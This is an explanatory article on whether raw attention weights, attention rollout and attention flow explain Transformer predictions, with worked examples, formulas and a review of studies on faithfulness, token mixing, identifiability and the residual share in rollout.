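# Attention flow, attention rollout and raw attention weights as explanations of Transformer predictions

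## What are attention weights, and when would they explain a prediction?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a text by repeatedly updating its representation of the word at each position, using information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most of today's language models descend from it. When a layer of the network updates a position, an attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that this position gives to another. The weights that a position gives out in one update sum to 1.

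Attention weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map over a sentence, so researchers and engineers often display them as an explanation of the model's output. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, attention might make models more interpretable. But above a Transformer's first layer, the weights refer to positions whose content already mixes several words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) therefore proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two methods that combine the weights of all layers into one score for each input word. Judging whether such scores explain anything requires knowing what the weights do inside the model and what an explanation should do.

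### From a sentence to an answer

In an example from Abnar and Zuidema, the model reads "the key to the cabinets" and predicts whether the next word, a verb, is singular or plural. The verb should be singular because its subject is "key", but the plural noun "cabinets" comes right before it and could mislead the model. The task is convenient because English grammar determines in advance which word should matter.

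The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each word is one token. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's place in the sentence. The vectors have 512 numbers in the original Transformer and 128 in the small model that Abnar and Zuidema trained. A classifier usually also gets an extra token called CLS, which stands for no word and only collects information for the classification. With CLS in front, the example has six positions.

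Each layer then computes three new vectors from each position's current one, by multiplying it with three matrices that the model learned in training. These are the query, the key and the value (the name "key" has nothing to do with the noun in the example). Queries and keys serve for matching. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a single number, and the larger it is, the more the first position will draw on the second. The value is the content that it draws. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

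softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The division by √d is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones would slow down learning. Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a row and divides the results by their sum, which makes every entry positive and every row add up to 1. Those entries are the attention weights.

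Suppose the scaled dot products of the CLS query with the keys of CLS, "the", "key", "to", "the" and "cabinets" are 0, 1, 3, 0.5, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 1.00, 2.72, 20.09, 1.65, 1.00 and 7.39, which sum to about 33.84. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of 0.03, 0.08, 0.59, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.22. The layer adds the six value vectors in these proportions, so the result for CLS consists mostly of the value of "key", with a smaller but substantial contribution from "cabinets".

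A layer runs several such calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The original Transformer has eight heads per layer. The layer joins their results, passes them through one more matrix and adds the outcome to the position's previous vector. This addition, the residual connection, carries each position's earlier content upward. A feed-forward block then applies two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function in between, and a second residual connection adds its output as well. Layers also rescale their vectors to keep training stable. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so attention is the only step that moves information between word positions, which is a large part of its appeal as evidence.

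The next layer repeats these steps on the updated vectors, using its own matrices. Abnar and Zuidema's model has six layers of eight heads, so it produces 48 tables of attention weights for a single sentence. Raw attention means the weights of one layer as the model computes them, usually averaged over the heads, and a statement about it is only meaningful if it specifies the layer. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS vector to compute the probabilities of "singular" and "plural". The model is right 96% of the time on this task.

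### Reading an attention matrix

The attention weights of one head, or of one layer after averaging, form a square table. The first row below holds the CLS weights calculated above, and the other rows are invented.

| | CLS | the | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLS** | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| **the** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| **key** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
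| **to** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **the** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **cabinets** | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Each row contains the weights for one attending position, and each column contains the weights that one position receives. In the row for "to", that position takes 0.40 of its new content from "key" and 0.25 from "cabinets". Every row sums to 1, but columns don't have to. The column for "key" sums to 2.27 and the one for the second "the" sums to 0.55.

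There are two common ways to get word scores from such a table. One is to take the row of the position from which the model reads its answer, as Abnar and Zuidema do with CLS. The other is to add up the attention each word receives from all positions, as in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), a comparison of language models with readers' eye movements. In the CLS row, "key" has 2.7 times the weight of "cabinets", but by column sums it has only 1.6 times the weight.

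Every cell of this table holds a positive number because the model is an encoder, in which each position can attend to every other, on its left or its right. The best-known encoder is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which uses the context on both sides in all its layers. In a decoder model such as GPT-2 or Llama, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model sets the dot products with later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero, so every cell above the table's diagonal would be zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of 1.

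Decoder models, which generate text, take the answer from a different place, the final vector of the last token. They convert this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step. For "the key to the cabinets", that is the vector at "cabinets", the only position that can draw on the whole phrase. To see whether the model expects a singular verb, one could compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

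### What an explanation has to do

For attention weights, an explanation is a list with one score per input token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this as the most common form of highlight explanation, where each score estimates how important the token was to one prediction. Some methods give signed scores, which separate the words that made a prediction more likely from those that made it less likely. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that "key" raises the probability of a singular verb while "cabinets" lowers it.

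Such a list can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what determined the model's output, or by its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people find important. For example, a classifier that uses only the last noun to decide whether a phrase is singular or plural would answer "plural" for "the key to the cabinets". A list with all its weight on "cabinets" would be perfectly faithful, even though an English speaker would find it absurd. The same speaker would find a list with all its weight on "key" sensible, but that list would misrepresent how the classifier reached its answer.

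The second kind of error is more dangerous because nothing about it looks wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because good-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any short summary of a large model leaves something out.

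Attention weights can look sensible to people without showing which words most influenced the prediction. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people judged the weights of a model with specially trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the same kind of model without that training. But searching the words in order of the specially trained weights took about 17 tries to reach the most influential word, more than searching in random order.

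Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for faithful attention weights. The weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and a very different set of weights should lead to a different prediction. They mainly tested a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention step on top. It did badly on both. On film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 to 1) of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving a word out. In one negative review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, and the output stayed the same. A much simpler network, whose attention step weighs each word's own vector before any mixing with its neighbours, reached a correlation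 with gradients of about 0.65 on the same reviews.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the second condition. They argued that a model learns the component that computes its attention weights together with all its other parts, so weights that a researcher inserts by hand don't belong to any trained model. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not refute the first, and that attention hardly mattered in some of the tests. On one set of news articles, a model with all weights fixed to be equal had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights. But they found the experiments on the first condition convincing, so agreement with an independent measure of importance was common ground in the dispute. The larger question is still open. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits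 of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls it contested and points out that most of the earlier tests used encoder models for classification.

### Three reference signals

A reference signal is an independent measure of word importance that researchers compare with an explanation. Research on rollout and flow mostly uses three such signals.

Blank-out replaces the input tokens, one at a time, with a token that stands for an unknown word. A word's score is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer "singular" a probability of 0.90 with "key" in the sentence and 0.50 without it, "key" scores 0.40. Work on text generators calls the same idea occlusion. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes masking or replacing a token and measuring, for instance, the change in the log-probability of a generated token.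 Blank-out bears directly on faithfulness because it tests how the model itself responds to a change. *Learning to Explain* (2026) lists two known weaknesses of the method. A sentence with a blanked-out word is unlike anything the model saw in training. The model may also reach the same answer another way, which gives a low score to a word that did matter.

Gradient-based saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a word's input vector. If f is the model's score for its answer and xᵢ is the input vector of word i, the word's saliency is the length of the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ. (Some researchers multiply the gradient by the vector instead.) One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all words, whereas blank-out needs a new run for every word. However, a gradient only describes how the output behaves very close to the actual input. Ferrando and colleagues mention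 saturation as a known problem. Where the output has levelled off, a small change to a word's vector barely affects it, even if deleting the word would change the answer.

Human eye movements are a different kind of signal because no model helps produce them. A reader's eyes jump from place to place, and the rests between jumps are called fixations. A word's total fixation time is the combined length of all fixations on it, including those after the reader has gone back to it. Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018), in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*, recorded 12 native English speakers at 500 measurements per second while they read 1,107 sentences at their own pace. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, averaged each word's total fixation time over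 these readers and compared the averages with scores from several models.

Agreement with fixation times can at best indirectly support plausibility, because people look longer at words that take more effort. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) cites reading research from 1980 in which processing load rose with rare words and with inferences at the ends of sentences. A reader might well spend more time on "cabinets" than on "key" because it is longer and rarer.

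### Comparing two rankings

Attention weights, probabilities and milliseconds have no common scale, so most of these comparisons use only the order of the words. Spearman correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from -1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Here are the CLS weights from above beside an invented set of blank-out scores:

| Word | Attention weight | Rank | Blank-out score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
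|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.08 | 3 | 0.02 | 4 | 1 |
| key | 0.59 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| to | 0.05 | 4 | 0.04 | 3 | 1 |
| the | 0.03 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 0 |
| cabinets | 0.22 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the last column and n is the number of words. With S = 2 and n = 5, this gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The two rankings differ only in the order of "to" and the first "the", which hardly anyone would care about. But if the attention weights had ranked those two correctly and put "cabinets" above "key", the coefficient would also have been 0.9, even though the wrong noun would now rank as the most important word. Spearman correlation treats a swap at the top of the list like a swap further down. A random ranking can also easily score well on a short sentence. Five words have 120 possible orders, and five of these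 reach 0.9 or more, so a random ranking scores that high about once in 24 tries. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the coefficient over 2,000 sentences in their main test.

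## Why do one layer's raw weights say little about the input words?

An attention weight connects two positions, and each position holds a single word only in the first layer. Suppose the attention matrix shown earlier belongs to a model's first layer. The position of "to" then draws 0.40 of its new content from "key", 0.25 from "cabinets" and only 0.20 from itself. If CLS gives this position a weight of 0.50 in the second layer, a heat map will highlight "to", although much of the information CLS takes from that position came from the two nouns. The residual connection adds the original "to" back in, but the second layer's weights don't show how much of it is left.

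Adding up the weights that a position receives over all layers doesn't solve the problem, because the same position may hold a different mixture in each layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) made this point in *On Identifiability in Transformers* and measured how strong the mixing is.

### How much of a word stays at its position

Brunner and colleagues used BERT-Base, which has 12 layers, and 408 sentence pairs with an average of 58 tokens. They computed gradient-based saliency for the vectors inside the model instead of for its output, which shows how sensitive the vector at each position and layer is to each input token. A token's share is its sensitivity divided by the sum for all tokens:

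share of token i at position j = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here xᵢ is the input vector of token i, eⱼ is the vector at position j after the given layer, and the bars stand for the size of the derivative.

| After layer | Median share of a token at its own position | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After one layer, more than two thirds of a typical vector's sensitivity is already to other tokens. At the top layer, the token at the vector's own position still accounts for 10.7%, about six times the 1.7% it would have if all 58 tokens contributed equally. Word 3 is therefore usually the best guess for what a top-layer weight on position 3 refers to, but most of the content there depends on other words. Those are mainly close neighbours, which suggests that a heat map of an upper layer is more likely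 to highlight the right part of a sentence than the right word. CLS is an exception, because it drew most of its context from around the boundary between the two sentences, far from its own position.

These percentages measure sensitivity to a tiny change rather than an amount of content, and other ways of assigning credit could give different shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The steady decline from layer to layer is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

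A second experiment seems to conflict with this. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn a position's final vector back into its input vector, then looked for the closest token in the same text. They found the right one 93% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for guessing. This doesn't make it safe to read position 3 as word 3, because the lookup can succeed with just enough of a trace to tell one token from 57 others. A word can be easy to recognise at its position even if it accounts for only a tenth of what the vector there depends on.

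### Almost uniform weights in a small model

Abnar and Zuidema also found that the attention weights in their six-layer model differed visibly between positions in the first couple of layers but were almost uniform above layer three. For an input of CLS and five words, that would mean a weight of about 0.17 on each position. Their explanation is that the vectors in upper layers have absorbed so much context that they may all carry similar information, in which case it hardly matters which of them the model attends to.

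One of their examples shows why such weights make a poor explanation. The model correctly predicts a singular verb after "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP is a tag that stands in for a proper noun. Changing "article" to "articles" flips the prediction. A single word therefore decides the answer, while the weights of the upper layers barely distinguish it from the others. (Over many sentences, the weights above the first layer also agree poorly with blank-out.)

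The observation rests on plots of three sentences from one small model and doesn't hold for Transformers in general. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, trained BERT-Base on five language tasks. On four of them, SEP, a token that BERT uses as a separator, was among the two kinds of token that received the most weight from CLS in the final layer. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, describe diffuse weights and the difficulty of tracing a prediction to its input words as a single "entanglement problem". The two are worth separating, because a sharp weight on a mixed vector looks like a clear answer and is therefore more likely to mislead than uniform weights, which are obviously uninformative.

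### Different weights, same output

Even in the first layer, where each position still holds one word, different attention weights can produce the same output, because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. Suppose three positions have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2. A heat map would highlight the middle word in the first case and the outer words in the second, yet everything the model computes afterwards would be the same.

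Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives exist in real models once a text is long enough. In BERT-Base, a head's value vectors have 64 numbers. For the output to stay the same, the changes to the weights must cancel out in each of these numbers. The changes must also sum to zero, so that the new weights still sum to 1. This gives 65 equations, with one unknown per token. With 66 or more tokens, the unknowns outnumber the equations, so there are infinitely many solutions, and small enough changes keep every weight positive. In Abnar and Zuidema's model, which divides vectors of 128 numbers among eight heads, the same argument applies from 18 tokens on.

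Their remedy is effective attention, which removes the part of each row of weights that contributes nothing to the output. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to the same effective weights, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which still give an output of 2. These weights no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some effective weights are negative. The weights in the example increase from left to right only because the values do. When each value vector has 64 numbers, effective attention keeps more of the original pattern.

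In BERT, the difference between raw and effective attention grows with the length of the text. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's middle layers put a lot of raw attention on SEP, but this peak disappears in the effective weights, so it had no influence on the output. In one example, the attention to CLS vanished too. Sun and Marasović checked this more systematically on their five tasks and found that SEP and punctuation lost weight, but CLS did not.

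However, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argued in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof ignores where the weights come from. A head computes them from queries and keys. If these vectors have 64 numbers each, the matrix of their dot products has a rank of at most 64, so the head can't produce every possible pattern of weights. For a sample of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review. All of these sets required a higher rank, so the head could not have produced any of them. They still consider the weights non-unique, but less so than the original proof suggests.

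Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, go further and defend attention weights as explanations. They propose efficient attention, which removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the weights' sum, so each row still sums to 1. The resulting weights can be negative, although they argue otherwise, and this makes them harder to read than ordinary weights. With the values 1, 2 and 3 from above, the raw weights 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 become about -0.15, 0.33 and 0.82.

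Neither variant does anything about mixing, since both still assign weights to positions.

### The dispute of 2019

The best-known arguments against attention as an explanation came from tests on networks other than Transformers. Jain and Wallace used a BiLSTM with a single attention step, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of network in their reply. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested text classifiers with one or two attention layers and examined only the last layer.

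Besides constructing misleading weights, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the existing ones among the words, 100 times per text. In the negative film review where "waste" had much of the weight, the median change in the output was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling also made little difference in many other texts where one word had a large weight. But when the model concluded from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes, shuffling often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in such records are near-certain signs of the disease, so the model depends on attending to them.

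Serrano and Smith tested whether attention weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter most, a weaker requirement than identifying important words. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the last step of the classifier. In one design, the final attention layer weights whole sentences after a recurrent network has processed them. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removing the top sentence nor removing a random one changed the predicted class. This is partly because texts are repetitive. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may reveal its topic.

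They then removed vectors one after another until the predicted class changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by gradient, meaning the sensitivity of the output to each attention weight. A good ranking should change the class after few removals. In all 16 models that mixed words before the attention step, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. So the weights were a mediocre guide even to the importance of the positions, and connecting positions with words is a further step.

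Mixing still seems to be part of the problem in these networks. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent network with one that mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals. With no mixing, it changed even sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace likewise found much higher correlations for the network that doesn't mix words. They too suspected that the recurrent network was the cause, because each vector it passes to the attention step can depend on every word in the text.

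Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with both arguments and experiments. They trained complete models to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible, rather than inserting new weights by hand for each text. This partly worked. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.41, where the maximum is 0.69. The weights that Jain and Wallace had constructed differed more, so their method exaggerates how freely attention can vary, but their basic finding that different weights can give similar predictions held up.

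Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original weights contain anything useful about individual words. They built a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and gave it fixed attention weights from different sources. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
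| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best on all three datasets, even better than those the simple network learned itself. The deliberately different weights mostly did badly, although they did as well as the original ones on a fourth dataset, of anaemia records. So a BiLSTM's weights do reflect which words are informative, despite the mixing. This result favours attention, but it is only limited evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be informative for the task, and useful to a second network, without having determined what the first network did with a particular text. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution to anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction.

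Some researchers doubt that attention is worth pursuing as an explanation. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes the more moderate position that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm by intervening in the model, for example by disabling a component.

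For a Transformer, the objections of 2019 and the mixing problem call for different remedies. A Transformer's attention moves information between positions, so the weights of the lower layers partly record how the words were mixed, whereas a BiLSTM mixes them in its recurrent network and leaves no attention weights to trace back to the words. Combining the Transformer's layers uses this record. It does not help if a layer's weights are a poor guide to which positions matter, or if other weights would have produced the same output, because the combined score inherits both faults. Abnar and Zuidema suggested that later work could apply their methods to effective attention instead of raw weights. But both methods treat a weight as an amount of information that one position passes to another, and effective weights can be negative.

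## How does attention rollout trace attention back to the input?

In a blog post about rollout and flow, Abnar follows the attention weights for "the key to the cabinets" through the layers. In layer 1, an extra input position for the missing verb attends mostly to "key". In layer 3, CLS attends mostly to that position, so the two layers connect CLS with "key" only in combination. Attention rollout scores an input word by multiplying the weights along each route from CLS to that word and adding the products.

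### From weights to word scores

Rollout works on the attention graph, a network whose nodes are the positions at each layer and whose edges carry attention weights. To build it, Abnar and Zuidema average the heads of each layer, which gives one matrix W per layer, and then add the residual connection. If the rows of V are the vectors that enter a layer, they simplify the layer's output to

V + WV = (W + I)V

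where I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The rows of W + I sum to 2, so they halve them:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

In A, every position keeps half of its earlier content and draws the other half according to its attention weights. The last step multiplies the matrices of all L layers, with the top layer on the left:

rollout = A(L) × A(L−1) × … × A(1)

The word scores are the row of this product for the position where the model reads its answer.

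Take a model with two layers and three positions, a, b and c, that reads its answer at c. These are the rows that matter, with the weights given to a, b and c in that order:

| Row | Raw weights | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position a | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 |
| Layer 1, position b | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Layer 1, position c | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Layer 2, position c | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

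Layer 2's raw attention ranks a far above b. For rollout, the adjusted layer 2 row says how much of each layer 1 row to take:

0.4 × (0.55, 0.45, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.22, 0.28, 0.50)

Now b scores higher than a, because position a already contained much of b's information when c attended to it. The highest score goes to c itself, although layer 2 gives it no attention. All of that score comes from the residual connection.

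Two paths lead from c down to b. The path through position a has a weight of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, and the path through position b has a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, for a total of 0.28. Matrix multiplication computes this total for every pair of positions at once. With six layers and six positions, there are already 7,776 paths between CLS and any one word.

Multiplying out the two-layer product gives 0.25 × (W₂W₁ + W₂ + W₁ + I). Only W₂W₁ follows routes with two attention steps. The other terms add up the raw weights of the separate layers. Without W₂W₁, a would score 0.20 and b 0.05 in the example, so the change in ranking depends on this term. But *From Transformer to Biology* (2024) found that dropping it hardly changed the scores in a two-layer model of the game Pac-Man. Rollout there was little more than a sum of the two layers' raw attention.

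Each row of A sums to 1, so the scores do too, and they can be read as shares. The scores are the same whichever answer one wants to explain. The rollout function in PyHealth, a software library for medical prediction models, accepts a target class but ignores it.

Abnar and Zuidema give rollout's computational complexity as O(d·n²) for d layers and n tokens. This is correct for tracing a single output row, which takes about n² multiplications per layer, but computing the full matrix takes about n³ per layer with ordinary matrix multiplication. For 12 layers and 512 tokens, a single row takes 3 million multiplications and the full matrix takes 1.5 billion. Both are fast compared with some alternatives. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) needed about two hours to compute gradient-based maps between all positions for 256 sentences, and five seconds for all their attention-based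 maps together.

### Heads and what they carry

Averaging can hide differences between heads. Suppose layer 2 in the example has two heads, and the weights of c are (1, 0, 0) in the first and (0.6, 0.4, 0) in the second. Their average is the row used above. To analyse a single head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply its matrix by the rollout of the layers below, in which all heads are still combined. The first head then assigns 0.275 to a and 0.225 to b, while the second assigns 0.165 to a and 0.335 to b, so b leads in the average only because of the second head.

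"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" combines the heads in the layers below the one being analysed, because a Transformer mixes the outputs of a layer's heads before the next layer uses them. The paper's appendix describes summing these heads rather than averaging them. With eight heads, each row of the sum adds up to 8, so adding the identity matrix I without first dividing by eight gives attention 8/9 of each row instead of half.

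*EEGChaT* (2025), a method for choosing electrodes in recordings from inside the brain, computes a separate rollout for each head by following head 1 through all layers, then head 2, and so on. This assumes that heads with the same number learn related features in different layers. There is little reason to expect this in a standard Transformer, where the numbering is arbitrary. *GMAR* (2025) also argues that treating all heads equally dilutes the important ones, but it weights the heads by gradients, so the attention weights alone are not enough.

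Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, worked out how the heads really combine. In a network with attention and residual connections but no feed-forward blocks, the output is, apart from a constant, a sum over all sequences of heads:

output = Σ (P(L) … P(1)) X (M(1) … M(L))

X contains the input vectors. P is the attention matrix of the head that a sequence uses in a given layer, and M represents how that head's learned matrices transform the content it passes on. When a sequence skips a layer through the residual connection, P and M are both the identity matrix for that layer. Rollout keeps the product of the P matrices, averaged over the heads, and drops the product of the M matrices.

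The dropped part can shrink a vector, stretch it or reverse its direction. In the example, b reaches c along two paths with weights of 0.18 and 0.10. If the matrices on one path reversed the content and those on the other left it unchanged, most of b's contribution would cancel out, but rollout would still give 0.28. The formula also takes the attention weights as given, so it leaves out any effect a word has by changing where other positions attend. Even this formula is no longer exact when the model has feed-forward blocks, because they are nonlinear.

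Abnar describes a case where rollout seems to go wrong. For the gap in "Mary convinced John of ___ love", a 24-layer BERT gave "her" a higher probability than "his", but rollout gave John more weight than Mary. Attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities, gave Mary more weight. Abnar explains that multiplying weights exaggerates the differences between words, which can magnify errors in the method's assumptions. The case is only suggestive, because nobody checked which name the prediction depended on.

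### Is the residual share really one half?

The 0.5 in rollout comes from rescaling the rows to sum to 1, not from a measurement. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) directly measured how much of a position's output comes from other positions. They split the vector that leaves a layer's attention step into the part from other positions and the part from the position itself, including the residual connection. The mixing ratio is the length of the first part divided by the sum of both lengths.

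On 992 Wikipedia passages, the average ratio was 18.8% in BERT-Base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, a similar encoder model. Rollout's formula implies 48.6% and 47.9%, which is slightly less than half because positions also attend to themselves. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the gap arises mainly because the learned matrices in these models tend to shrink the vectors that attention passes on, and because the largest weights often go to positions whose vectors are already short.

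The ratio also varies too much for a single number to represent it. Within BERT-Base, it ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% and was higher in early layers than in late ones. In the middle and upper layers, it was 19% to 30% for masked words, compared with 15% to 20% overall. The average also differed between models, from 37% in the smallest BERT to 15% in BERT-Large.

The split between attention and the residual connection affects how rollout ranks the words. If attention gets 0.19 in the three-position example and the residual connection 0.81, the scores become 0.13 for a, 0.06 for b and 0.81 for c. This puts a ahead of b again, as in layer 2's raw attention. Rollout ranks b above a only if attention's share is above about 0.42.

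The share given to attention also determines how many attention steps a typical path contains. In a 12-layer model, rollout gives only 7% of its total weight to paths that use attention in three layers or fewer. If attention's share were 0.19, those paths would get 82%. Dong and colleagues conclude that networks with residual connections rely heavily on short paths, which fits the lower share better.

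However, the estimated amount of mixing depends on the measure. By the gradient-based measure of Brunner and colleagues, a token contributed less than a third of the total at its own position after BERT's first layer, whereas rollout would assign it at least half. Their results differ from those of Kobayashi and colleagues partly because the two groups sum contributions differently. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from all other positions before taking the length, so opposing contributions cancel, while Brunner and colleagues add the sizes of the separate sensitivities, which can't cancel.

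Modarressi and colleagues tested what the choice does to rollout. They trained BERT-Base on three classification tasks and compared rollout's scores for CLS with gradient-based saliency (the version that multiplies the gradient by the input vector). The table shows the average Spearman correlations:

| Residual connection in rollout | Sentiment of film reviews | Logical relation of two sentences | Hate speech |
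|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | -0.11 | -0.06 | 0.12 |
| Fixed at one half | -0.24 | -0.05 | 0.13 |
| Measured for each position and layer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Giving the residual connection a fixed weight of 0.5 was no real improvement on ignoring it, and for film reviews it was worse. Using measured shares helped on all three tasks, so the fixed weight seems to be a large part of what is wrong with rollout in these models. It can't be the only problem, because correlations of 0.19 and 0.27 are still weak. Measuring the shares also requires the vectors inside the model, so the attention weights alone are not enough.

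### Why the rows become alike in deep models

Each row of a rollout matrix is a weighted average of the rows one layer further down. Such averages usually lie closer together than the rows they average, so the rows tend to become more similar with every layer. In an extreme case, a single layer makes them identical. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives the example of two positions that attend only to each other. Their raw weights, (0, 1) and (1, 0), do not overlap, but the residual adjustment turns both rows into (0.5, 0.5).

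When all rows are the same, rollout gives the same word scores for every position. Rollout still ranks the input words for a classifier that reads only CLS. But if a model labels each word's part of speech, rollout would give the same explanation for every label.

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far a matrix is from having identical rows. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. If these are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the coefficient is 0.2. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no overlap. The coefficient of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their coefficients. If each layer's matrix has a coefficient of 0.6, the product of six layers therefore has a coefficient of at most about 0.047, and the product of twelve has at most about 0.002.

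In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured the coefficient in Transformers that predict people's age from 72 medical variables, such as glucose and cholesterol. Each variable has one position. They trained models of different depths and averaged each model's rollout matrix over the people in the test set. R² is the share of the variation in age that a model accounts for.

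| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.689 |

With 20 layers, the rows were practically identical, yet the predictions were about as good as with three. The coefficient roughly halved with each additional layer. It would halve exactly, equalling 0.5 to the power of the number of layers, if all positions had the same attention weights and differed only through the residual connection. The speed of the decline therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the residual connection contributes half. With a residual share of 0.81 and identical attention weights, the coefficient would still be about 0.015 after 20 layers.

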